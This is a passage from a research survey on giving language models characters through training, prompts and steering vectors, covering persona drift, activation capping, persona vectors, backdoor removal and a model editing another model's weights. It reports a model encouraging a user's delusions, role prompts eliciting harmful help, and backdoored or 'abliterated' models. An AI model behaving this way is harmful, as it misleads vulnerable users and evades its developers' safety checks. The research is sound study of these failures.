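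Each character begins as a list of about ten handwritten first-person statements. In the first stage of training, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers questions with this list in its system prompt, and the small model answers the same questions without it. Training then makes the small model favour the larger model's answers over its own. The trained character is therefore a copy of a prompted one, but the small model shows it without a prompt.

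In the second stage, the small model writes about itself in its new character. It produces 10,000 texts, such as diary entries and letters to an earlier version of itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Fine-tuning on this material adds character details that were not in the original list.

### Pressure to drop the character

Maiya and colleagues tested how well the characters held by giving the models 500 ordinary prompts, each followed by one of eight instructions to stop role-playing or answer neutrally. They trained a small classifier to tell the eleven characters apart and used it to check whether the responses still showed the right character. They ran the same test on models with the character in a system prompt and on steered models.

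With system prompts, the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained characters had the best average across the three models.

Part of this advantage comes from the wording of the instructions. Some told the model to respond as it normally would. A model trained to be sarcastic can obey and stay in character, because sarcasm is normal for it, while a prompted model has to drop its role. Other instructions asked for a neutral tone, and a model that stays sarcastic after one of those is ignoring the user. A company might prefer a model that drops the character in that case.

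In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner and the trained model then had to continue the conversation. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. After only the first stage of training, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen, so the later training on texts the models wrote about themselves made the characters more durable. Maiya and colleagues did not report this test for prompts or steering.

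They also had a model pick the more coherent of two in-character answers. The table shows how often it picked the trained model's answer.

| Trained character compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the answers used to train the small models, so it may have favoured text like its own. Even so, the prompted Gemma did almost as well as the trained one. Steering was hard to adjust. Maiya and colleagues had to tune its strength by hand for each model, and a Llama steered to be "sarcastic" answered a question about vaccines with a stream of capital letters and hyphenated insults.

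Training had a small effect on general ability. On MMLU, the loving character and one devoted to human flourishing scored within about 3 points of the original models. Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned character lost much ability. But training Qwen to adopt either of the two benign characters lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about 7 points, and raised its score on a test of common-sense reasoning by more than 10.

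### Persona vectors

Maiya and colleagues made one steering vector for each complete character. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead capture single traits, such as sycophancy, and require only a written description of the trait. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, set out the recipe:

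1. A strong language model turns the description into instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and a set of neutral questions.
2. The model to be steered answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the researchers discard answers that did not follow their instruction.
4. The researchers compute an extracted vector from the two sets of answers in the usual way.

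A persona vector thus summarizes what a prompt does to the model's activations. If a model can't show a trait when prompted, this method can't extract a vector for it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can also use the vector to monitor a trait, or subtract it to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

Maiya and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found MMLU scores fell as they steered more strongly. Estimates of the drop vary. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU and a trivia test typically changed by less than 5%. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested steering with individual features of the activations. Making an 8-billion-weight Llama concise or diplomatic lowered its MMLU score by 5 to 10 points, and making it emotional or creative lowered the score far more. Academic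 questions already call for a concise answer, so steering towards concision changes little.

*PERSONA* (2026) avoided the loss by predicting a suitable strength for each situation. On MMLU the predicted strength was close to zero, so the model kept its accuracy because the character was hardly applied. This may be what a user wants, but it doesn't show that a model can be both strongly in character and fully accurate. Prompted expert personas also lowered accuracy on factual questions, and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that personas helped on some measures but not on others.

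### New tasks and several traits at once

Subbiah and colleagues tested how well persona vectors work outside the setting that produced them. They made 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhyme or frequent similes, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each vector, they searched for the layer and strength that expressed the trait most while keeping the text coherent.

Even on the kind of question used to extract the vectors, steering toward some traits barely produced them or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, formal tone and step-by-step structure worked well in both models. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the worst, perhaps because they matter at particular places in a text, while steering affects every token. Many vectors had weaker effects when the models wrote emails or summaries, with more failures on summaries. A few had stronger effects, including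 the one for tweet style. A different judge scored the emails and summaries on a different scale, so some of the change may come from the scoring.

A character consists of many traits, so Subbiah and colleagues also tried several ways of applying two vectors together. The table shows four of the results, on scales from 0 to 100. A single trait had scored about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

| Model | Method | Average trait score | Coherence |
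|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Each vector at its own layer | 49.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen | Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama | Each vector at its own layer | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama | Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Averaging vectors of equal length kept the text coherent, but both traits became weaker and one often dominated. With four vectors on the email and summary tasks, most methods produced little or no sign of the traits. The study didn't include a prompted model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a prompt would have produced all four traits.

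Putting the whole character into one vector, as Maiya and colleagues did, avoids this interference but may lose detail. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) compressed backstories of about 200 tokens into 384 numbers. The compressed versions kept broad features such as political orientation but lost subtler ones, such as a person's specific money worries.

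### Long conversations

Prompted characters fade as a conversation goes on. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) measured personality traits during long dialogues and found that they drifted from the assigned persona towards the traits the same model shows without a persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that drift can begin within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the system prompt has less influence on each new token as other text accumulates. In *RoleBreak* (2026), a test of spoken role-play with conversations of about 22 turns, the strongest system first broke character at turn 10.4 on average.

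A prompted character can also weaken when the agent harness drops the system prompt. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) notes that several harnesses have failed to restore the prompt when a session resumes. The earlier conversation still shows the persona, but on its own it keeps the model in character less reliably. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make a model play a prompted character less faithfully, so a sibling model that reasons better may be worse at staying in character.

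Training doesn't guarantee that a model will stay in character either. *OSPD* (2026) compared ways of training models to play characters and scored how consistent the models were as the dialogue got longer.

| Training method | After 10 turns | After 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example replies | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| *OSPD*'s own method | 88.2 | 83.0 |

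The most durable characters came from training the model on its own conversations of up to 40 turns, which probably taught it to recover from small lapses. All the models also had a brief description of the character in the prompt, so the scores reflect training and prompting together. The robustness tests by Maiya and colleagues covered at most two turns, so they don't show how long the characters in that study would last.

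### Keeping a model within its normal range

The default assistant is also a trained character, and it can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five system prompts for each role and 240 questions. They averaged the model's activations for each role, then subtracted the mean across roles from its average activation when it answered as itself. The model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close it is to its default character.

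Part of this axis already exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to two base models and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to", the completions more often described helpful people such as therapists and consultants. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant largely from characters the base model could already play.

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the nature of AI. In one example, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried.

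The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so length alone does not explain this movement. Practical requests could bring a model back to its normal range. Qwen, playing a broker of inside information, returned there after several requests for explanations and then refused to help with a fake passport about half the time. A long test on coding tasks could therefore miss drift that a short emotional conversation would reveal.

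Lu and colleagues reduced the drift with a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum value τ for the activation's position along the axis:

h → h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one. If τ is 10, the formula raises a position h·v of 4 to 10 and leaves a position of 12 unchanged. Reference-grafting, which Le and colleagues used on locked models, sets the position to a fixed value every time, whereas capping changes it only when the model leaves its normal range.

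Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the models on prompts that assign a role to elicit harmful answers. Capping reduced the rate of these answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In replays of a few long conversations, the capped models stopped encouraging delusions and isolation.

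This is good evidence for intervening in the activations, because ordinary steering often reduces a model's ability, while capping caused no measured loss. The figures may be somewhat optimistic, since Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the layers and the minimum value. The prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of attempts successful. Capping also protected a character that post-training had already created, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether it could hold a model to a new one.

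### What a model says about itself

A personality questionnaire is a quick way to check a substitute's character, but it works only if the model's answers about itself reflect how it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by steering four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters towards taking risks. They measured the models' choices in two games, where turning over more cards or pumping up a balloon further increases both the reward and the risk of loss. The models also filled in a general personality questionnaire and one about risk, in separate sessions with the same steering vectors.

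The vectors came from four kinds of source. The table gives the median effect of each kind relative to the spread of effects from random vectors. The researchers counted an effect as real if it was above 3.5 on this scale.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
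| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors built from descriptions of people, including one made with the persona-vector method, led the models to describe themselves as risk-takers but not to take more risks, even at higher strengths. Vectors built from the models' own choices made them take more risks but not describe themselves as risk-takers. Only 7% of their effect on risk-taking carried over to the other game, so these vectors captured a way of playing one game more than a general tendency to take risks.

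Only the task instructions seemed to affect both the models' choices and their self-descriptions. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed superficial cues from the steering vectors, mostly to do with choosing larger quantities, 32% of the effect on choices remained. Adding a vector for risky choices and subtracting one for risky self-descriptions, or the reverse, made the models' choices and self-descriptions point in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of combinations, depending on the model.

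The evidence comes from two simple games and small models, and another experiment gives a different impression. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* describes a Gemma 3 12B model that was trained to choose risky or safe options and could then report its own tolerance for risk. A single trained vector reproduced the behaviour. Steering affected choices and self-reports at roughly the same layers, but two different directions can act at the same layers. The vector that fine-tuning produced was closely aligned with words such as "risky" and "safe", so it might have changed both kinds of answer partly by making those words more likely.

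A questionnaire is therefore a poor way to judge a steered character, especially when the vector came from a description of that character, because the vector may have changed only how the model describes itself. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompts, so prompted characters need the same care. Maiya and colleagues avoided self-reports by telling a model to adopt one of two traits, without saying which, and having a judge identify the trait from the model's reply to an ordinary request. A test of a disposition such as caution should also require the substitute to make choices that have downsides, in several different tasks.

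## Why do fixed steering vectors fall short of training?

Trained characters mostly held up better than steered ones, and many vectors weakened on new kinds of text or when combined with others. One possible reason is that a fixed vector is too simple, because it pushes the activations the same way whatever the model is reading. Another is that a good vector exists but subtracting averages is a poor way to find it. A better search would fix a badly chosen vector, but if any fixed vector is too simple, only a method that adapts to the input will help.

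### The limit in a single layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a table of weights W. Adding a steering vector v to the input gives

W(x + v) = Wx + Wv

The extra term, Wv, doesn't contain x, so the output moves by the same amount for every input. Training instead changes the weights by some amount ΔW:

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

Here the extra term depends on x.

Suppose the layer has a single weight of 1, so that it computes y = x, and we want y = 2x. Training can achieve this exactly by doubling the weight. A fixed steering vector adds the same constant c to every output, but the output needs to rise by 1 at x = 1 and fall by 1 at x = −1. This leaves errors of 1 − c and −1 − c, whose squares add up to 2 + 2c². The sum is smallest when c is 0, so the best fixed vector leaves the output unchanged.

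This example is as unfavourable to steering as possible, because the inputs average zero. If the inputs are 9 and 11, the outputs must rise by 9 and 11, and a constant shift of 10 leaves errors of only 1. In general, with μ as the average input, the effect of a weight change splits into two parts:

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

A fixed vector can reproduce ΔWμ, which is the same for every input, but not the part of the weight change's effect that differs between inputs. The size of that missing part depends on how widely the inputs vary around their average and how strongly the weight change acts on that variation.

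Nor does the argument prove anything about a whole network, because the later layers are non-linear. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, x and g, and the next layer computes

y = x + max(0, x + g) − max(0, g)

If g is −10 and x lies between −10 and 10, both maximums are zero and y = x. Adding the fixed vector (0, 20) raises g to 10, and then y = x + (x + 10) − 10 = 2x. Adding the same vector to every input therefore doubles each x. This works only because the next layer could already double x, but g had kept that computation switched off. We would have to measure real models to learn how often they contain unused computations like this.

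### The same question for prompts

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out a similar limit for prompts in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* They studied prefixes, which are lists of numbers that an optimiser can set freely, placed before the text. Ordinary words are a special case of a prefix, so a prompt can't do anything in this layer that a prefix can't.

An attention layer gives each token a weighted average of information from the tokens before it and from the token itself, with weights that add up to 1. If a prefix of one token takes a share α of the weight, the result is

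new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × p

where p depends only on the prefix. Suppose a token had placed 60% of its attention on one word and 40% on another, and the prefix takes half. The two words now get 30% and 20%, still in the ratio 3 to 2. The prefix can reduce the influence of the text as a whole and pull the output towards p, but it can't make the second word count for more than the first. A longer prefix pulls the output towards a mixture of several such points and leaves the ratio unchanged too.

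Fine-tuning can change the ratio. In one of the paper's experiments, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but an optimised prefix did not.

Prompts have one advantage over fixed vectors because they can affect some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. The share α depends on how well the prefix matches each token's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte saw this uneven pattern when they measured how a steering instruction changes a model's activations.

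The limit again applies to one layer. Once a prefix has altered the activations, the next layer computes its attention from the altered values, so the ratios there can change. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov et al., 2024) shows that, with a suitable transformer and a long enough prefix, a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, and a deeper transformer can approximate any function from one sequence to another. But the proof relies on weights chosen for this purpose, and pretraining on text isn't designed to produce such weights. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a good enough prompt exists for every task in an ordinary language model.

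### How much of fine-tuning is a constant shift?

In theory, fixed vectors could therefore have very little effect or a great deal. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured this effect in 18 language models with up to about 27 billion weights.

They used LoRA (small added weights) to fine-tune each model on 17 tasks and 9 behaviours. The tasks have labelled answers and range from yes-or-no reading questions to multiple-choice questions at graduate level. The behaviours fall into three groups:

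- Four are traits, such as answering in a given language, persona or format.
- Three are transformations, such as copying the input or returning its last word.
- Two are arbitrary maps, a letter cipher and a lookup table of words, whose rules the model could not have met in pretraining.

Gröger and colleagues then split the effect of each weight change into its constant and varying parts, as in the formula above, and ran the model with only one of the two parts. The table shows how much of the gain from fine-tuning remained.

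| Material | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary maps | 74% | 26% |

The constant part alone kept most of the gain in every group. It kept 92% on the transformations, even though the correct answer differs for every input. As in the example with g, the model can already copy a text or pick out its last word, and the constant part switches that operation on. The maps kept the least, which makes sense because the model had no such rule to switch on.

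The right-hand column, however, shows that the varying part alone kept 61% of the gain on the tasks. Two other ways of removing the constant part left 84% and 75%. Either part alone can apparently produce much of the gain on these tasks, so the fine-tuned model did not depend on a constant shift, even though one would have been enough.

The paper also reports that fine-tuning moved the activations for different task inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to their common direction. Random weight changes gave 0.84, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The activations for different inputs probably share an average that is large compared with their differences, so almost any weight change moves them in similar ways. Running the models with one part missing provides better evidence.

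#### Learning the shift directly

If a constant shift in activations is enough to match fine-tuning, an optimiser should find one without fine-tuning the weights first. Gröger and colleagues trained one steering vector for each layer and added it to the activations at every token.

The vectors raised accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, averaged over the 17 tasks and 18 models. LoRA reached 74.5%, so the vectors recovered all of its gain. The two methods were within 1.2 percentage points of each other on every task and within 1.1 on every model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors contain about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million in the LoRA.

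Fixed vectors did not fall short of training on these tests. Sinii and colleagues had likewise found that reasoning vectors recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning, and these tests cover many more models and subjects.

These results are limited evidence about training in general. Fine-tuning all the weights reached only 71.8%, less than either of the smaller methods, which suggests that the training settings did not suit it. The 17 tasks also require short answers from a fixed set, so part of the gain may come from learning how to answer that kind of question. Finally, each set of vectors was used for only one task, whereas post-training produces a single model that has to translate one request, refuse another and debug the program in a third. The same fixed vectors can't be right for all three unless the model already distinguishes between them.

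Steering with a fixed vector also requires that the model already have the ability. Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on copies of the open model OLMo-2-7B that its developers saved during pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while fixed vectors managed only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods were about equal. The earlier copy still had to learn something new about most of the scripts, and of the two methods only LoRA could teach it. The model learned simple text classification sooner, and vectors raised its accuracy on that task from 57% to 86% after only 9 billion tokens.

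### Extracted and trained vectors

Most of the steering results in earlier sections used extracted vectors. Gröger and colleagues compared three kinds of extracted vector with their trained vectors on the nine behaviours. The first was the ordinary difference between average activations, the second was the main direction along which the individual differences vary, and the third came from a model's activations after it read worked examples. They chose each vector's strength on 200 instructions and tested the vector on 800 others. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the answers showed the behaviour.

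| Behaviours | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Four traits | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Three transformations | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Two arbitrary maps | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| All nine | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference comes from how the researchers found the vectors, since both columns contain fixed ones. The trained vectors had the advantage of more information, because the optimiser adjusted every number in them to fit examples of the wanted answers, whereas the extraction methods left only one number to tune. Even so, in most cases a fixed vector that worked well existed, and subtraction did not find it.

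The gap is smallest on traits, the usual subject of steering research, but the trained vectors also did worst there, scoring only 0.45. Trait vectors like those Subbiah and colleagues tested on emails and summaries may therefore work poorly both because they were extracted badly and because the traits themselves are hard to steer.

Gröger and colleagues also measured how precise a vector has to be by changing the length of trained vectors or rotating them away from their original direction. At least 90% of the gain survived between 0.80 and 1.34 times the original length, and up to a rotation of 34 degrees. Half survived up to 50 degrees. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a vector that is only roughly right can easily be too far off. Rotating one trait's vector towards another trait's vector did more harm, and 13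 degrees was enough to reduce the gain to 90%. An averaged vector will therefore lose effect quickly if it picks up a little of a neighbouring trait because the contrasting texts also differed in that trait.

Extracting a vector from prompts, as the persona-vector method does, has a further problem. When Gröger and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt, the change in activations varied more from input to input. The constant part of this change kept less of the gain than the constant part of LoRA's change did, and the two pointed in almost unrelated directions. Averaging over inputs discards the varying part, so a vector extracted from a successful prompt may omit much of what made the prompt work.

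Extraction can work well, as it did in Le and colleagues' reference-grafting, but they could read the correct setting from the unlocked state.

#### Can a vector teach?

A trained vector can also store new information. Trained vectors scored 0.83 on the arbitrary maps, although nothing in pretraining teaches a model which letter stands for which in an invented cipher. The vectors supplied the letter table, which the model was able to apply. They have enough room to store it, since any rearrangement of the 26 letters takes only about 88 bits to write down and the vectors contain tens of thousands of numbers.

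Gröger and colleagues propose counting an ability as already present in the model only if a constant vector works on inputs that the optimiser never saw. If the gain is limited to the training items, the vector has stored those items. By this test a lookup table of words counts as stored information, because knowing the entry for one word doesn't help with the next. A cipher is less clear-cut. Its key needs only 26 letters to cover every possible word, so a vector that stores the key will pass the test on new words even if the model didn't know the cipher before.

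### Prompting against steering

Trained vectors beat extracted ones, but either could still be worse than simply asking the model for the behaviour. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared all three methods. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in a specified concept. Another model rated each answer on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score combines the three ratings and is zero if any of them is zero, so a vector that fills an answer with the concept but ruins the grammar gets no credit.

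Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. Vectors computed as simple differences of averages and vectors taken from sparse autoencoder dictionaries were far behind. One method that trained a vector from examples was much more competitive.

Steering has performed better in later work. On AxBench with Gemma-2-2B, Gröger and colleagues report a score of 0.87 for their trained vectors and 0.21 for the difference of averages. The ranking in the original paper therefore partly reflects the quality of the vectors available at the time. It also reflects the behaviours tested, because a named concept is easy to request in words. Instructions are less useful for behaviours that nobody can describe or that the model was trained to avoid.

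### When extraction fails

Steering with extracted vectors works for some behaviours but not others. Even when it helps on average, it can have no effect or the opposite effect on individual questions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs in the activations that would predict when steering is unreliable, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

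Before any averaging, one can take the difference in activations between the two texts in each contrasting pair. Across the 36 sets, steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions than when they did not. The example with one weight explains why. If some inputs need a shift of +1 and others need −1, the average shift is zero, and the same thing happens in many dimensions when the differences point different ways. Braun also found steering more reliable where the texts with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector.

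These measurements are useful in practice because anyone can make them before steering. If the differences vary widely in direction, their average is unlikely to work well as a steering vector.

Braun concludes that extracted vectors fail when the model's representation of the behaviour is too complex to be described by a straight line. Less pessimistically, the results of Gröger and colleagues suggest that the activation differences between texts may point in different directions because the texts themselves vary. Some other fixed vector might then still produce the behaviour through the later layers. Deciding between these explanations would require training vectors on the behaviours where subtraction failed. If the trained vectors also failed, the problem would be the use of a constant vector.

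The same study compared seven types of prompt, and the results give some support to the more pessimistic view. For a given behaviour, the prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others. The difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the wording of the prompts. However, all seven vectors came from averaging, so they could also share a weakness of that method.

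#### One vector, four tasks

Much of the intuition behind steering comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a direction in a model's activations corresponds to a concept. On this view, a longer vector should mean more of the concept, and the sum of two vectors should mean both concepts. Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples to both expectations in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

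In one experiment, an optimiser trained a single direction and four strengths so that each strength would steer a model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. Each strength produced only its intended task, so increasing the strength did not give more of the same behaviour. In the other experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task.

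Nothing about this is impossible for a network of simple units. Writing s for the strength, the expression

max(0, s − 1) − 2 max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)

equals 1 when s is 2, and 0 when s is 1, 3 or 4. Later layers can combine units like these to respond to one strength and ignore the others.

Hewitt designed the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show what can happen, not what usually does. One could object that such vectors are unnatural and that differences of averages correspond better to real concepts. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Gröger and colleagues found that a trained vector kept most of its effect when they made it a fifth shorter or a third longer, which suggests that the linear picture is adequate over short distances. The experiments give no reason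 to expect that scaling a vector beyond that range would simply weaken or strengthen the same behaviour.

Someone using steering to imitate a sibling model therefore has to test every strength for side effects, not just find the highest one that leaves the text readable. Each combination of vectors needs its own test too. When Subbiah and colleagues applied trait vectors together, the vectors interfered with one another, which may be a milder case of what Hewitt produced on purpose.

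#### Switching off backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a hidden trigger. It resembles a password lock, except that the person testing the model wants to remove the behaviour rather than trigger it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by steering them. They were thinking of users who download "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Thousands of these are available, most uploaded by individuals, and users have no easy way to know whether the uploader changed anything else.

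One of the directions came from earlier work by Anthropic, which had used six questions to build a probe for detecting when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Steering along this probe's direction worked no better than steering along random ones. Evidently, a direction can be good for recognising a state without being good for changing it. A probe can rely on something that merely accompanies the bad behaviour, and steering along that direction won't change the behaviour unless it acts on a cause.

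A steering direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would hardly need the direction. Le and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the password. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking them.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, probably because these benchmarks often score only a single letter. A steered model may still rank the right letter highest when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph, where each token builds on the ones before it and small errors accumulate. A circuit-broken model in the grafting experiments showed the same pattern. Similarly, the short-answer tasks on which fixed vectors matched LoRA give little evidence about whether the vectors leave longer writing intact.

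### Steering that depends on the input

Some methods fall between adding a fixed vector and retraining the network, because they make small, selective changes. Lu and colleagues' activation capping, for example, acts only when the model has left its normal range. Other methods change the weights slightly.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* builds a steering direction from weights. It fine-tunes a model twice on a small amount of data, once to show a behaviour such as sycophancy and once to show the opposite, and subtracts one weight change from the other. Adding the result to the model's weights changes the behaviour and often generalises further than activation steering. This could be because a weight change includes the term that varies with the input. But the weight directions come from training, while activation vectors often come from subtracting activations, so the advantage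 may again be due to how each was found.

#### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

In a more unusual example, a language model edited another model's weights directly. For *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 800 million weights, better at mathematics. According to the Chinese news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* (IT之家), Astra could read and change the weights from a Python environment and run the model on practice problems up to 50 times. It could not use gradients or a training loop.

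Astra found that the small model often got stuck repeating the same few lines. In an early check, 85 of 96 answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. It traced the repetition to a direction that two of the model's layers, 15 and 19, were adding to the activations, and edited 131,072 weights in those layers to counteract it. This is 0.016% of the total. The table gives the results in percent, as listed by Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*

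| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| Answers that reached the token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

The gain in mathematics seems to come from the model finishing more of its answers. Before the edit, about 7% of answers ended before the limit, and a similar percentage were correct. Afterwards, about 67% ended before the limit and 48% were correct. The model could evidently already solve many of the problems when it didn't get stuck. The same explanation applies to the improvement in following instructions, which Astra had not been asked to work on. A penalty on repeated text, a common sampling setting, addresses the same fault without changing the weights, so a full comparison would include one.

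#### Why this is a small weight change

Barry reports that a steering vector does the same job as Astra's edit. A weight edit and steering can be the same thing because of how a layer is built. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the text so far, multiplies a fixed list of weights by that number, and adds the result to the activations that the next layer receives. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". In their tests on open models, these lists of weights, taken from well-chosen neurons, steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

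Let aⱼ be the activation of neuron j and wⱼ its output list, so that the neuron adds aⱼwⱼ. If v is the direction that goes with looping, we can replace wⱼ with wⱼ − cⱼv, where cⱼ is a number we choose. The neuron then adds

aⱼwⱼ − aⱼcⱼv

and all the edited neurons together add an extra

−(c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …) v

This is steering along −v, with a strength equal to the sum in brackets. The strength depends on the input because the neurons' activations do. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 when the model is looping and 0 otherwise. With c = 2, the edit adds −6v during a loop and nothing the rest of the time. A fixed vector would add the same amount in both cases. If the sum is about the same for all text, the edit reduces to steering with a fixed vector.

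An edit of this kind needs few weights because it uses existing neurons to detect the situation and changes only their output lists. Each list is as long as the model's activations, which is 1,024 numbers in this Qwen model. The edit changed 131,072 weights, exactly 128 times 1,024, which is consistent with Astra having changed the output lists of 128 neurons.

The remaining step is to choose which neurons to edit and by how much. Astra spent about 8 hours on this and ran the model 28 times. Barry recognised the choice as a linear program, a standard type of problem that involves finding the best values under linear conditions. Solving it took a couple of runs of about a minute each and changed only an eighth as many weights. Astra's achievement was therefore mainly the diagnosis, since ordinary software can find the edit once the looping direction is known.

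Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the eight experiments in the original post vary in the strength of their evidence. Some rest on thousands of trials that readers can check from the released files, and some rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Takehi and colleagues released complete logs for all eight experiments.

The control was Gemma 3 270M, a still smaller model that rarely gets stuck in loops. Astra's best edit raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Gemma's low score did not come from a single fault that changing a few neurons could correct.
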